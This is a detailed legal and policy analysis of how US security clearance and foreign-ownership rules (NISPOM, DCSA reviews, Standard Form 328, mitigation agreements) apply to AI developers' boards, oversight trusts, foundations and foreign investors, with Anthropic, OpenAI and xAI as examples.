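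Individuals can challenge a final decision to deny or revoke a clearance. Executive Order 10865 of 1960, one of the legal bases for the NISPOM rule, normally entitles them to written reasons, a chance to reply, and a hearing where they can have a lawyer and question witnesses. The head of the department can skip these steps if national security requires it. For most contractors' staff, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to a board. Courts rarely reconsider the merits. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance.

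These protections are weakest where directors might need them most. A director cannot appeal if the government withdraws a temporary clearance, as with the interim clearances described earlier. A cleared director also cannot use this process to challenge an agency's decision to exclude them from a program for lack of need-to-know, because that decision does not deny a clearance. A suspension takes effect before any hearing, so a chair who eventually wins an appeal could find that the company appointed someone else months earlier to save its own clearance.

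## Trusts and foundations that appoint an AI developer's board

Some AI developers have a body above the board that chooses the directors. Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI has a foundation, each meant to hold the company to a public mission when managers or investors might prefer something else. The NISPOM rule has no category designed for such bodies, so DCSA has to fit them into categories meant for officers, shareholders and parent companies. The category it chooses affects whether trustees or foundation directors can learn anything about classified work.

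### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' returns against a stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company had described its structure in October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a first public sale of shares. Five classes of stock divide control:

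| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including on the other directors |
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
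| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

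The Trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees own no part of Anthropic. When it announced an earlier appointment, Anthropic said the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

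Trustees can also influence the company without replacing anyone. They advise its leaders on major decisions, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). As of 2023, Anthropic's charter entitled them to advance notice of certain board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post written shortly before the share sale, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one such action. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), went further and described a power to block important decisions. Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's terms when that report appeared, but four days later it filed the trust and founder agreements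 as exhibits to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 on terms it had discussed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of OpenAI Group and special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time.

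The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures or stop the release of a model. These powers are more direct than any the Trust's share gives Anthropic's trustees.

At the time of the reorganization, all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, Kolter could attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive the information its directors got about safety.

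### Are they key management personnel?

DCSA's handbook lists every director of a corporation as key management personnel, so Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board would be key management personnel of that company regardless of their Foundation role. It is harder to classify Anthropic's trustees and anyone who, like Kolter in 2025, sits only on the Foundation's board.

The eCFR definition covers "entity officials" with direct or indirect authority over a company's management or its classified contracts. DCSA makes the final decision, but the better reading is that the definition includes trustees and foundation directors, because a body that can remove most of a company's directors has indirect authority in any ordinary sense. Anthropic could argue that its trustees are not company officials, since they hold no office there and are independent of its managers. But the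 definition also includes people who hold a majority interest, and they need not hold an office either.

DCSA could also treat the body itself as a parent company. Under the rule, a parent owns at least a majority of another entity's voting securities, meaning securities that entitle the holder to vote for directors. This definition works when the votes that elect directors and the votes that decide everything else go together. At Anthropic they are separate:

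- The Founder LLC has a majority of the general vote but elects only a minority of the board.
- The Trust elects a majority of the board but has no general vote.
- Each holds a single share, so neither has a majority if DCSA counts shares.

OpenAI's case may be simpler. If the Foundation appoints directors through a special class of stock, and no other stock carries a vote for directors, the Foundation owns all the voting securities and is a parent despite its 26 percent stake. DCSA would then decide whether the Foundation needs its own clearance or can be excluded as an organization.

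DCSA could examine the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust as well as its trustees. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which the trustees run to achieve a goal instead of to benefit particular people, so the trustees are the obvious people to examine.

Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares that give them no authority over the company, so those shares alone should not put anyone from either firm on Anthropic's list. (Whether a foreign shareholder has influence is a separate question.) But Amazon's cloud service hosted Claude on classified networks, and Amazon's cleared staff may have seen more of that work than any trustee could.

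The cover page of Anthropic's registration statement describes the Trust's powers but does not mention facility clearances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing's risk factors cover the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which the company warns could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already existed when DCSA granted the company its Top Secret facility clearance, so DCSA must have accepted some treatment of the trustees. It could have cleared them, let the company exclude them, or left them off the list of key management personnel. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed which, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how DCSA would treat its Foundation, so any account of either body's status is an inference from the rules.

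### Clearing the trustees

Several members of these bodies have had careers in which clearances are common. Fontaine advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense and technology and does some classified studies. Chris Liddell, a director chosen by the Trust, was a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. Paul Nakasone, who was a director of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company at the time of the reorganization, had led the National Security Agency. These backgrounds don't show that any of them has a clearance today or has access to classified information through Anthropic or OpenAI.

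A trustee who still held a clearance from other work could not use it to inspect Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic would have to put the trustee forward, and a contractor can normally request clearances only for its employees and consultants. The rule defines a consultant as someone under contract to the company and "compensated directly" by it, so if Anthropic hired its trustees as consultants, it would be paying the people who are supposed to be independent of it. Listing them as key management personnel avoids this problem, which gives a trust that wants access a reason to want them listed.

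Even if DCSA found all the trustees eligible for Top Secret information, they might see very little of it. Need-to-know depends on tasks essential to fulfilling a classified contract, and choosing directors is not obviously one of them, so the holder of the information could still refuse to show them any. An agency could brief the trustees under its own authority, but then the company's customer would decide what they learned about the company.

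Clearing the trustees would also give the government influence over who serves. Trustees who are not US citizens could not get an ordinary clearance, which is awkward for a body meant to serve humanity as a whole. DCSA is part of the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court over the limits on Claude's use. If Anthropic's facility clearance depended on a particular trustee's clearance and the government suspended that trustee's clearance, the company would have to remove the trustee or risk losing its own clearance. Since the trustees choose their own members, Anthropic's managers might not have the power to remove one.

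Trustees who expected their clearances to come up for review might be slower to oppose the department that reviews them, even if the government acted in good faith.

If DCSA cleared only some trustees, those trustees could not share the classified information they learned with the others. If two of five trustees were cleared, for example, the Trust could vote to remove a director for reasons that the other three were not allowed to hear.

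### Excluding the trustees

Exclusion avoids these problems, but it requires Anthropic's board to state that the Trust, or each trustee, does not occupy a position that would enable it to adversely affect the company's performance of classified contracts. That statement is hard to reconcile with the Trust's purpose, and the Trust would have chosen most of the directors voting on it.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted directors to be accountable when its decisions could "reach far beyond Anthropic". Letting a military use Claude to select targets would surely be such a decision. Either the Trust can get that decision reversed, in which case the board's statement will look false, or it provides no check on some of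 the most dangerous uses of the company's models.

The board could try excluding the trustees individually. If they act by vote, no single trustee can replace a director, so the statement might be true of each of them. However, the required wording also allows for excluding an entity, and the same statement would be much harder to make about the Trust as a whole.

Anthropic's better argument is that trustees are further from the work than directors are. An excluded director can vote to turn down a classified contract, while the Trust's main power is to replace directors and hope that the new ones vote differently. DCSA already accepts the exclusion of ordinary directors, so it has less reason to object to excluding trustees. The narrow reading of the resolution separates authority over management from authority over classified contracts. That reading fits a trust that only elects directors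 better than it fits the directors themselves, though it would fit less well if the Trust could also block a decision about a classified contract.

OpenAI could not easily make this argument about the members of its safety committee, because the committee could stop a deployment on a classified network directly if it counts as a release. OpenAI would do better to seek clearances for the members and ask the agency to accept that reviewing the deployment is part of the contract. Otherwise the committee would have to approve or halt a system without knowing what it was for. California's agreement would not solve this, because a state cannot give an observer at board meetings access to classified federal information.

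A company could also make the exclusion statement true by changing its charter so that the trust or foundation has no say over classified contracts. This would satisfy the rule, but it would also let the company avoid its overseers by moving a controversial project onto a classified network.

The greatest risk for an excluded trust may come after it intervenes. Suppose Anthropic's Trust replaced the company's directors because they had approved a surveillance contract, and the new board cancelled the contract. DCSA could conclude that the exclusion statement had been wrong and demand that the trustees be cleared or give up some of their powers. That would be an aggressive use of the rule, since a supplier can end a contract for many reasons unrelated to security, but the possibility could make trustees hesitate to intervene.

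DCSA could avoid the contradiction by leaving the trustees off the list of key management personnel. The board would not have to make a statement about them, and the Trust would keep all its powers. The trustees would know no more than if they had been formally excluded, and might know less, because they would not be entitled to the annual security briefing that key management personnel receive.

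### Can a trust judge directors without seeing the work?

A defender of these structures could reply that trustees do not need to see classified information, because their job is to choose good directors and they can judge directors on unclassified evidence. If someone has to look at the classified work, the trust can appoint directors who hold clearances.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the two sides argued in public about the limits on Claude's use, so the trustees did not need to see classified documents to decide whether the company was right to refuse the department's terms. Many future disputes could be similar. Under the NISPOM rule, a contract counts as classified if performing it requires access to classified information, even if the contract document and its terms are unclassified, so trustees may be able to read what the company has agreed to.

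The trustees would find it much harder to learn whether the customer was keeping to those terms. Giving them security clearances would not necessarily help, because Anthropic itself cannot see the department's prompts. That argument is weakest when someone inside the company knows something important and cannot tell the trustees.

Suppose the example company set up a trust to elect the two cleared independent directors and the three excluded Americans, who together hold five of the nine board seats. A cleared engineer then reports that the agency is using the company's model in a way company policy forbids. The chief executive thinks the use is defensible. One cleared independent director agrees, and the other wants to end the contract.

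Neither director can give the facts to the trustees or to the three excluded directors whom the trust also chose. The trustees might notice that two people they respect disagree, or one of the two might resign. The trustees could then ask for a new review or replace someone, but they would not know which director was right and could easily dismiss the wrong one.

Appointing more cleared directors would help, but the company has to put each one forward for a clearance, so managers could influence which of the trust's directors learn about the classified work. A trust could reduce that influence by refusing to appoint anyone until the board had made the trust's chosen director formally responsible for supervising classified contracts.

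Replacing a director can take months. According to loops, Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and his seat, one of four that the Trust fills, was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties. A clearance investigation would further delay a replacement's access to classified work.

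DCSA's handbook expects a company's chief executive, president and chair to hold clearances. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is both president and chair. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed what either can see, but they would normally be cleared before any director the Trust elects. Both are also among the founders who control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

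In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If they did so in a dispute over a classified program, most of the employees would know as little about it as the trustees and would probably have to rely on what the founders could tell them. Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Trustees with that focus may be content to check that the board followed a sound process, which they can do without classified information. The board could do that and still approve a dangerous use.

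OpenAI's overlapping boards make it easier for its Foundation to get information about the company's classified work. A Foundation director who also sits on the company's board could be cleared to see that work directly instead of relying on someone else's report. That director could not share the details with uncleared colleagues at the Foundation, but could consider them when voting. The drawback is that Foundation directors deciding whether to remove the company's directors would mostly be deciding whether to remove themselves. Adding cleared directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would make it more independent, if the agency accepted that they had a need to know.

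## Testing whether foreign investors amount to control or influence

Investors, like trusts and foundations, can have power over a developer without running it. If any of them are foreign, DCSA must decide whether their power puts the company under FOCI. If it does, the government can require changes to the company's board as a condition of its clearance.

### The definition and the factors

The definition in section 117.11 of the NISPOM rule has two parts. First, a foreign interest must have power over the company that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Second, the foreign interest must be using that power already or be able to use it in future, whether directly or indirectly. The eCFR text gives as examples ownership of the company's securities, contractual arrangements, and the ability to "control or influence the election or appointment" of even one board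 member.

A foreign investor can meet this definition without seeking classified information. For example, a shareholder might have enough power to make an AI developer stop the military from using its models to select targets. That could harm the performance of a classified contract, even if the shareholder's only concern was safety. The definition does not distinguish between that shareholder and one acting for a hostile government, although DCSA can consider the difference when it assesses the risk.

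The second part of the definition refers to "the foreign government" where the first refers to "a foreign interest". Read literally, the second part would leave out private investors independent of any government. However, the parallel instructions for agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, use "foreign interest" throughout. The NISPOM rule also lists government ownership as a separate factor, which would make little sense if only governments counted. Companies should therefore assume that the definition covers private foreign investors too.

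DCSA weighs eight factors together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- any enforcement actions for transferring technology without authorization
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would receive
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest's position, including whether it is a majority or a minority and who stands behind it
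- any security agreements between the United States and the countries involved
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company.

The rule doesn't assign fixed weights to the factors DCSA considers. DCSA could accept a 10 percent stake held by a pension fund from an allied country but object to the same stake held by a state-owned company from a country that spies on the United States. It could also accept an investor while the contractor works on Secret contracts, then ask for stronger protections when the contractor seeks Top Secret work.

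A company that is already cleared can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates protections in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. DCSA will invalidate the clearance if the company cannot or will not agree on them. The company can dispute a FOCI finding, and DCSA must tell it how to appeal.

### Standard Form 328

DCSA gets much of its evidence from Standard Form 328, the *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*. A company submits the form when it applies for a clearance and again when its answers change significantly. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) dates the current revision February 2026. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* reports questions and thresholds from that revision, and they match those in the May 2025 edition. The instructions in that earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining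 to Foreign Interests* (2025), explain what each question covers.

| Question | What the company must disclose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign ownership of the company | 5 percent of any class of stock or of total capital commitment |
| 2 | The company's own stakes in foreign businesses | 10 percent |
| 3 | Foreign directors or managers | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Any, even if never used |
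| 5 | Contracts and other arrangements with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts and obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7 | Foreign income in the last fiscal year | 5 percent from one source, or 15 percent in total |
| 8 | Managers who also work for or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Any other means of foreign control or influence | Any |

A "foreign person" includes any entity a foreign person controls, so a fund registered in Delaware counts if a Gulf state controls it. Investors from the same country can also pass the 5 percent threshold together, even if none of them does alone.

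Listed companies might not know who owns their shares, because brokers often hold stock in their own names. If brokers or other nominees hold 5 percent or more of a class of voting stock, the company must identify each foreign institution with at least 5 percent of the votes. It must also report whether any investor has tried to influence the company's management appointments, policies or strategy, even if the attempt failed.

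A company must answer yes to Question 4 if a foreign investor can veto the appointment of a chief executive, even if the investor has never used its veto and owns very few shares.

Question 5 also covers side letters, oral understandings and visa sponsorships. A company with many small foreign contracts can summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense and make up less than 5 percent of its gross income. But it must name every supplier of foreign products or services that it uses in government contracts. For an AI developer, these could include a foreign company that supplies part of its software.

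The company must report what collateral it has pledged for its debt and whether lenders could take over its operations. If a loan can convert into shares, the company must state what percentage the lender would own after conversion. This disclosure can reveal a future shareholder who is not yet in the share register.

The threshold for total foreign income fell from 30 percent to 15 percent, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*. An AI developer that sells subscriptions worldwide could easily exceed the new threshold without any foreign shareholders. The 2025 edition of the form also added a personal disclosure statement in which managers with foreign positions must describe their duties, the share of their time they spend on the foreign business and how often they visit it. The form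 counts directors and trustees as managers.

A company that answers yes must supply documents, which DCSA uses to judge whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk that creates and what to do about it. A company can lose its clearance for a false answer, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime.

If a company submits the form in confidence, the government will use exemptions in the public-records law to keep it from the public. But a company's account of its own investors is not normally classified, so the clearance rules do not stop a director excluded from classified work from reading the company's copy. The director could use it to check what management has told the government about foreign influence.

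### Why no percentage settles the matter

The 5 percent threshold only determines what the company must disclose. The NISPOM rule sets no percentage at which a company comes under FOCI or below which an investor can be ignored.

The size of a stake does not determine whether its owner can choose a director. Under ordinary voting rules, shareholders with a majority of the votes can fill all nine seats on a board, and an investor with 12 percent can fill none without their support. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate. An investor with just over 10 percent of the votes can then be sure of filling one of the nine seats. A contract can also give a seat to an investor with 1 percent or deny one to an investor with 20 percent.

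The NISPOM rule distinguishes between foreign investors with a right to a board seat, whose nominees can vote on how the company is run, and those with only non-voting shares. If an investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat, a resolution by the existing board may be enough to protect classified work. If it has a right to a seat, the usual agreement requires at least one outside director, even if the company is under American control. Giving a small investor a seat can therefore change a board more than selling a much larger non-voting stake.

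Investors without votes or board seats can have other rights that matter. A board observer cannot vote but may hear everything the directors hear, and a lender may be able to veto new borrowing. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations, has asked the Pentagon for examples of how the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply to observers and veto rights, which suggests that companies are unsure how much such rights count.

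### The example company's two investors

The example company would have to disclose both of its foreign investors, but for different reasons.

| Question | Japanese investor | Gulf fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shares | Yes, 12 percent | Yes, 6 percent |
| 3. Directors | Yes, because its nominee is not a US citizen | No |
| 4. Power over appointments or decisions | Yes, because it can name a director | No, unless a contract gives it such power |
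| 5. Contracts | Yes, any agreement that gives it the seat | Yes, any agreement under which it bought the shares |
| 8. Managers with foreign positions | Yes, if its nominee also works for or represents it | No |

The other non-citizen director also requires the company to answer yes to question 3. If the Gulf fund owns all the non-voting stock, the company would have to disclose the fund even if it held only 1 percent of the company overall, because the 5 percent threshold applies to each class of stock separately.

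If every other share carries one vote, the Japanese investor has about 12.8 percent of the votes. Its board seat would probably count as FOCI, even though the other eight directors can always outvote its nominee. The definition covers influence over the appointment of a single director, and the rule provides a type of agreement for investors who have a board seat but do not control the company. That agreement would have little use if a minority seat never counted as FOCI.

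The Gulf fund has less influence, although its government ownership counts against it. Because it has no votes, board seat or special contract rights, DCSA might require only a board resolution. If DCSA considered this fund alone, it could even conclude that the company was not under FOCI.

Other dealings could reverse the order. Suppose the company trains all its models in a data center financed by a $2 billion loan from the Gulf fund, which can take over the building if the company misses a payment. The fund could then put more pressure on management than the Japanese investor could, even though the Japanese investor has twice the shares and a director. DCSA would be right to worry more about the loan than about either shareholding.

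### Foreign investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

All three companies have taken foreign money, but they have published much more about who invested than about what rights the investors received.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. OpenAI would have to disclose a stake that large on Standard Form 328. However, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, so SoftBank's shares alone do not let it choose any. SoftBank's business ties with OpenAI may matter more. In January 2025 the two companies announced Stargate, a data-center venture with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as its chairman. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was another initial funder. If OpenAI depended on such partners for computing power, they could have influence beyond their shareholdings.

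Anthropic's announcement of a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 named GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, as one of two lead investors and MGX as a co-lead, but did not give the size of their stakes. An investor with 5 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares would reach the form's 5 percent threshold. Under the share structure that Anthropic adopted for its public sale, however, that investor would have only about 2.5 percent of the general vote and no say over the board majority that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

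According to Anthropic's registration statement, its non-voting Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a foreign buyer could acquire votes that the American seller never had. But the Trust and the founders' company hold most of the power over Anthropic's board, so the citizenship of the trustees and founders could matter more to DCSA than that of any outside shareholder.

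xAI named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign fund, among the investors in a $20 billion round in January 2026. SpaceX acquired xAI the next month. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, so small foreign shareholders cannot elect a director without his support. DCSA could also consider foreign ties that do not involve SpaceX shares. Musk runs Tesla, which builds cars in Shanghai, and question 9 covers any other means by which a foreign person could influence the company.

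Outsiders can find large shareholdings in listed companies through securities filings, since investors must report owning more than 5 percent of a class of registered voting stock. But outsiders usually can't see side letters, loan terms or rights to receive information. DCSA can require all of these, along with any record of investors trying to influence management. Its findings are not normally public, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether any of the three companies is under FOCI.

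To grant Anthropic's facility clearance, DCSA must have either found that the company was not under FOCI or been satisfied with the protections in place. The clearance doesn't show how DCSA would treat later investments, which Anthropic must report if they significantly change its earlier answers about FOCI.

### The separate review of foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury Department, also reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, as well as certain smaller investments and property purchases. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to undo it. DCSA can do neither, but it can deny the company a clearance.

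CFIUS reviews a transaction, while DCSA reviews the whole company for as long as it has a clearance. A foreign customer who provides 20 percent of a developer's revenue could concern DCSA even though CFIUS would have no investment to review. Neither agency's approval binds the other. If CFIUS had cleared the Japanese investor's purchase of its 12 percent stake years ago, DCSA would still have to decide whether the investor's board seat put the example company under FOCI.

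When a foreign investor buys into a company that needs access to classified information, CFIUS and DCSA review the deal in parallel. By law, CFIUS normally has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, while DCSA has no comparable limit. A company must notify DCSA as soon as it begins negotiating a merger or takeover with a foreign interest, and must include a plan for containing the foreign influence. If the company and DCSA cannot agree on the plan's main terms, or if the company breaks the reporting rules, DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation.

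### The proposed rule for unclassified contracts

The Pentagon has proposed a procurement rule that would extend ownership reviews to companies that never see classified information. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 7, would apply to defense contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million and would carry out laws that Congress passed for fiscal years 2020 and 2021. The department argues that foreign adversaries have used their stakes in uncleared contractors to obtain sensitive technology and unclassified information.

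Each company would have to submit Standard Form 328 and identify its beneficial owners, the people or organizations that really control its shares. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a contract until DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. If its ownership created a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree to protective measures and put them in place within 90 days.

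For a company without a clearance, the proposal replaces the usual concern about classified information with a broader one. A foreign interest's power would count as control or influence if it could create a national security risk, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or harm the company's ability to perform the contract.

The proposal exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a particular contract creates a national security risk. The department has not yet chosen that official. A standard subscription to an AI model would probably be exempt by default, but the official could easily conclude that a model used for military planning involves sensitive data or systems.

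The proposal could affect developers that avoid a facility clearance by supplying their models through a cleared partner. Such a developer would still have to disclose its investors if its own subcontract were worth more than $5 million and fell outside the exemption. The proposal does not specify what protective measures an uncleared company would need. Those measures could restrict what a foreign shareholder or its nominee learned about unclassified work, which the exclusion rules for classified information do not cover.

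The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of cleared facilities that DCSA oversees. This rough figure starts with the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year and assumes two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder.

CODSIA supports the aim but objects to much of the design. It argues that DCSA may lack the staff for the extra reviews and that the agency's computer system is slow and often offline. Routine contract extensions could stall while a company waited for DCSA, even if nobody had found a problem with its owners. CODSIA also wants the department to define "sensitive data, systems, or processes" and to let contracts proceed when the government causes the delay.

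The deadlines are another concern. A contractor would have three business days to report a change that might put it or a subcontractor under FOCI. After DCSA notified it of a risk, it would have 10 business days to start a plan for dealing with it. CODSIA points out that a company may need consent from its investors or lenders before changing their rights. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, reported in June that early commenters considered the 90-day limit unrealistic because DCSA's existing FOCI reviews often take 40 weeks or more.

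Listed companies have particular trouble tracing foreign ownership because their shareholders change every day. CODSIA asked the department to make clear that scattered foreign shareholders with no other influence do not by themselves create a risk that a company cannot fix. That would be sensible, because otherwise a company could spend much of its effort tracing passive shareholders even when a lender with a veto poses a greater risk.

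The department received 36 public comments by the July 6 deadline, when the rule was still a proposal. DCSA expected the final version by October 1, according to ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule* (2026). Companies bidding for defense work should check whether the department has since issued the final rule, and whether it has changed the commercial exemption or the deadlines.

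## Choosing an agreement to contain foreign ownership

Once DCSA has found that foreign ownership puts a company under FOCI, DCSA and the company have to agree on how to contain it. The eCFR text lists five main instruments. The mildest is a formal statement by the existing board. The strictest transfer the foreign owner's votes, and in one case its legal title to the shares, to government-approved Americans.

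The choice of agreement depends mainly on whether the foreign owner has a right to a board seat and whether it effectively owns or controls the company. Even if a company qualifies for one agreement, DCSA can reject it and require a stricter one or a combination of several. The agency can also customize the terms, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, an undated web page with sample texts.

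| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Who joins the board | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses | Extra limits on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a seat | Nobody | Shares and any votes | Access to classified information | None |
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a seat | At least one outside director | Votes and its seat | Access to classified information | None |
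| Special security agreement | Owns or controls the company | Outside directors, usually three | Votes and a minority of the seats | A board majority and access to classified information | Proscribed information usually requires a special finding |
| Proxy agreement | Owns or controls the company | Proxy holders, usually three | Title, profits and a veto over a few major decisions | Votes, seats and access to classified information | None |
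| Voting trust | Owns or controls the company | Trustees, usually three | Profits and a veto over a few major decisions | Title, votes, seats and access to classified information | None |

### Board resolutions

DCSA illustrates the use of a board resolution with a British citizen who holds 10 percent of the votes but cannot appoint a director.

In the resolution, the existing directors identify the shareholder, describe its shares and acknowledge the company's security duties. They also certify that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not have it, and can be effectively kept from it. Every year the board must confirm to DCSA that the resolution is still working. Every director and all other key management personnel must receive a copy, so even directors excluded from classified work learn which foreign shareholder it covers.

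This certification is narrower than the one a board makes when it excludes one of its own directors, because the board does not have to state that the shareholder could not use its position to harm classified contracts. The board could truthfully pass the resolution even if the shareholder publicly campaigned against military uses of the company's models, although DCSA might then ask whether the shareholder had more influence than its votes gave it.

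A resolution might be enough for the example company's Gulf fund, but it would not address influence from sources other than shares. If the fund had also lent the company money for a data center, DCSA could ask the company to renegotiate or end the loan. If a company depends on foreign customers, DCSA could ask it to broaden its sources of income. DCSA could also require the company to separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business, which would make it harder for other employees to notice the unit's work.

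### Security control agreements

A security control agreement covers a minority investor with a right to a board seat. DCSA gives the example of a Danish corporation with 25 percent of the votes. The example company's Japanese investor has about half that share, but its board seat puts it in the same category.

Under this agreement, the investor keeps its votes and its nominee, who becomes an inside director and can still take part in ordinary business decisions. The company must also add at least one outside director. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) describes outside directors as a balance to inside directors, so an investor with two nominees might have to accept two outside directors.

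With one inside director, the example company needs at least one outside director, which takes its board from nine members to ten. Neither of its two cleared independent directors can fill the role, because a new outside director must have had no previous involvement with the company. For the board to stay at nine, a current director would have to leave.

DCSA describes this agreement as having no access limitations. This means the company can receive even proscribed information without a special finding about its foreign ownership, but the agreement does not give the inside director access to anything.

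A security control agreement can therefore slightly improve oversight of classified work. The example company would have three cleared non-executive directors instead of two. But the new director's job under the agreement would be to keep the foreign investor away from classified work, and none of the required qualifications concern the safety of the company's models.

### Special security agreements

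A company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls needs a stronger arrangement. Kitzman lists majority ownership and effective control as alternatives, so either could be enough to require one. This could matter for AI developers with unusual share structures. If a foreign investor owned 55 percent of a developer's shares but an American trust elected most of its directors, DCSA could still treat the company as foreign-owned because of the investor's majority stake.

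Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its voting rights and a direct say in running the business. It cannot have a majority on the board, and outside directors must outnumber inside directors. The owner can normally use its votes to help elect the outside directors too, but DCSA must approve them.

The board in DCSA's template has five to seven members: three outside directors, one or two cleared American officers who are also directors, and one or two inside directors.

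If the Japanese investor raised its stake in the example company to 55 percent, a seven-member board would consist of the chief executive, the president, three outside directors and two inside directors. The template has no seat for six of the current directors: the two cleared independents, the three excluded Americans, and the non-citizen who represents no investor. Every director who could see the classified work would be either an executive or new to the company.

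DCSA could agree to a larger board. If all nine directors stayed and the investor gained a second seat, the company would need three outside directors to outnumber its two inside directors. The board would then have 13 members, seven of them cleared. The two independent directors could keep supervising the classified contract, and the new directors could learn about the company from them.

### Proscribed information and national interest determinations

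A company under a special security agreement can receive Confidential and most Secret information without any further finding about its owner. Access to proscribed information, which is anything Top Secret or in one of the four specially controlled categories, normally requires a national interest determination. This is a finding that giving the company the information is consistent with US national security interests.

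For most contractors, DCSA handles the process. Under the current regulation, the authority that clears the company makes the determination, although DCSA's web page still suggests that the agency awarding the contract does. The clearing authority can decide by itself for Top Secret information and special access programs, but for the other categories it needs the agreement of the agency that controls the information. For communications security, that agency is the National Security Agency.

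The company can start using one category of information while it waits for a decision on another. If the Office of the Director of National Intelligence refused, for example, an AI developer might be able to adapt its model for a Top Secret military network but not for one carrying compartmented intelligence.

A determination can cover a program, a project or a single contract. The controlling agencies do not have to agree again when the company renews a contract or wins a new one with the same provisions, if its access needs stay the same. But DCSA must review the company's access if the foreign ownership changes materially, the threat to the information increases, or the company's security record falls below satisfactory. An investor that buys more shares could therefore put existing intelligence work at risk.

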